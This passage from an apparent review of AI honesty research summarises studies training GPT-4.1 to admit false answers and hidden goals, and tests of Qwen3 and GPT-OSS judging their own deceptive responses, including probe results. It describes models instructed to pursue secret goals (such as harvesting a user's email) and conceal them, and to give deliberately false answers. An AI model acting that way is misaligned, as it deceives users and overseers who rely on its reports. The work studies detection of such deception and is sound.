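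An uncensored model has no record of writing those responses, so classifying them this well requires only knowledge of the subject. The result still shows that a model can recognise a claim as false even though it regularly makes that claim when a user asks.

### Training a model to own up

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit false answers. They turned 385 school-level questions into 770 short conversations, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer to each question. In one pair, the user asks what the death of cells due to injury or disease is called, and the assistant answers either correctly with "Necrosis" or incorrectly with "Apoptosis". The user then asks, "Were you telling the truth in your previous response?" The assistant says yes after the right answer and no after the wrong one.

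The researchers had scripted the false answers, and the training taught GPT-4.1 both to give them and to admit them. On 400 new questions, the trained model gave a false answer 39 per cent of the time. When the researchers inserted correct and incorrect answers into its turn and asked whether they were true, it judged 96 per cent of them correctly. It had not chosen those answers, so it must have been checking them against what it knew. GPT-4.1 had scored 99 per cent on this test before the researchers trained it, so it already had the ability.

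The training had a much larger effect on tasks where the model had a reason to hide something. In four long tasks, the model's instructions gave it a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights or getting a user's email address, and told it not to reveal the goal. The researchers then asked the model whether it had a secret goal. They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of secret goals the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct. The untrained model never admitted a secret goal and scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98. When the trained model had no secret goal, it claimed to have one in at most 1 per cent of cases.

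When questioned further, the model revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the details of the goal, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. Giving the model a harmless cover story to use if it accidentally revealed something made no difference in three of the four tasks. The model was less forthcoming when asked whether its behaviour was harmful.

This striking change in honesty is not evidence of memory, because the secret goal was still in the model's instructions and the model could re-read it. The model also reported what the instructions had told it to do whether or not it had succeeded. In another test, the trained model answered questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It did somewhat worse than on its own tasks but far better than the untrained model, so most of its success at detecting a secret goal did not depend on having done the tasks itself.

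Some of the confessions may also have occurred because GPT-4.1 became less likely to follow system instructions, which included the order to keep its goal secret. When the system's instructions conflicted with the user's, it followed the system's 72 per cent of the time before training and 61 per cent afterwards. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the result but was unlikely to be the main cause.

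### Admitting what is false or what one disbelieves

The false answers in the original training data were also ones the model could recognise as false. To separate falsehood from disbelief, Li and colleagues used expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version of the model to call that answer false, which matched the facts, and another to call it true, which matched what the model seemed to believe.

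Training on the facts removed most of the honesty about secret goals, while training on the model's beliefs preserved much of it. The model therefore seems to carry over a habit of reporting what it believes. But it learned nothing between giving an answer and judging it, so its beliefs were the same at both times. The training cannot show whether the model learned to report what it believed when it answered or what it believes when asked.

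In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li used GPT-4.1's own mistakes. They asked the model each question ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly in 40 to 80 per cent of attempts. They then trained one version to admit wrong answers it had actually given, and another to admit scripted wrong answers it had never given. The questions and wording were otherwise the same.

The version trained on scripted errors admitted secret goals much more often. It was also better at telling wrong answers from right ones when the researchers put an answer in its turn and told it to defend the answer and conceal any mistake. The share of wrong answers it confessed to was 48 percentage points higher than the share of right answers it disowned. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as for the untrained model.

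Training on the scripted errors also made the model less reliable. On factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the version trained on scripted errors was wrong 48 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the version trained on its own mistakes. A version trained with the original method from *Spilling the Beans* was wrong 43 per cent of the time. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that models trained this way are suitable only for auditing.

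They also compared the two versions on new questions by showing them wrong answers and asking whether the answers were correct.

| Training | Rejected wrong answers that the model never gives | Rejected wrong answers that the model does give |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted errors | 89% | 27% |
| Its own mistakes | 89% | 47% |

Both versions were much better at rejecting wrong answers they would never have given. We would expect this if they were comparing each answer with what they would say now, because that comparison catches known falsehoods but often misses honest mistakes.

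Rejecting all these answers was correct, because the question was about accuracy. If the researchers had asked "did you lie?", the correct reply for a sincere mistake would have been no. A model that learns to reject more of its mistaken answers may therefore become better at reporting errors without becoming better at reporting lies.

It is still unclear why the scripted errors worked better. One explanation is that a model believes its own mistakes, so training it to call them false teaches it to contradict itself. But Chaurasia and colleagues found that the training carried over about equally badly whether the model made the mistakes only occasionally or most of the time. They tested one model with a single evaluation, so the result does not rule out a role for belief.

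### Was the deception apparent at the time?

Asad and colleagues asked models directly about their earlier state. They showed Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B their own responses and reasoning, along with a definition of deception. Each model had to say whether a response was deceptive and whether this would have been apparent from the reasoning it likely used at the time. The researchers warned the models not to rely on hindsight.

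The deceptive responses came from prompts with instructions to give a false answer. For comparison, the researchers included responses to the same questions from prompts without those instructions. A separate model, GPT-5 Nano, had labeled each response as deceptive or not, based on the response and its reasoning.

| Model | Deceptive responses it called deceptive | Other responses it called deceptive | Share it said was apparent at the time, among those it called deceptive |
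|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 92% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97% | 1% | 77% |

The rates for calling a response deceptive imply a d' of about 2.9 for Qwen and 4.2 for GPT-OSS, so both models recognised deception very well. But GPT-5 Nano had labelled the responses by reading the same text, so re-reading is enough to reach these scores. The reasoning could even show that the prompt had asked for a false answer.

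The figures for whether the deception was apparent at the time are much weaker evidence, because they cover only responses that the model had already called deceptive, and deception was defined as intentional. After calling a response intentionally deceptive, a model can hardly answer that it could not have known. A useful control would include false statements that the model believed when it wrote them, so that the correct answer would sometimes be "no".

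Asad and colleagues also looked for signs of recognition inside the models. They trained probes on the activations just before a model judged a response, and these distinguished deceptive responses from others with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. The probes worked about as well when the model saw its answer without its reasoning.

The researchers then applied the same probes to the model's activations as it wrote. The probes trained on answers alone scored a deceptive response higher than a non-deceptive response to the same question in 66 to 69 per cent of pairs. However, some random directions did as well or better, so the researchers found no evidence that this kind of recognition was active as the model wrote. The model might have registered the deception in some other form, or the comparison with random directions might have been too insensitive to detect the recognition.

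In the same study, the models stated how likely each answer was to be correct when they gave it. The researchers later showed the same model only the question and the answer in a new conversation and asked again. When asked for false answers to one set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen rated them on average 5 to 7 per cent likely to be correct in the original conversation and about 5 per cent likely in the new one. A model can therefore give a low estimate afterwards by assessing the answer again, without remembering that it had doubted it.

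To test for such a memory, an experimenter could make two runs end with the same false sentence about the library, "It opened in 1962." In one run, a document gives 1962 and the model repeats it sincerely. In the other, the document gives 1958 but includes an instruction to state 1962. The experimenter would then replace the cached entries for both documents with those for the same neutral text, keep the entries for the question and answer, and show the model the archive caption. Both runs would now contain the same words, and in both the model would know that 1962 was wrong. If it admitted to having known this when it answered, but did so only in the run where it had lied, its report would have to depend on the cached entries that were kept.
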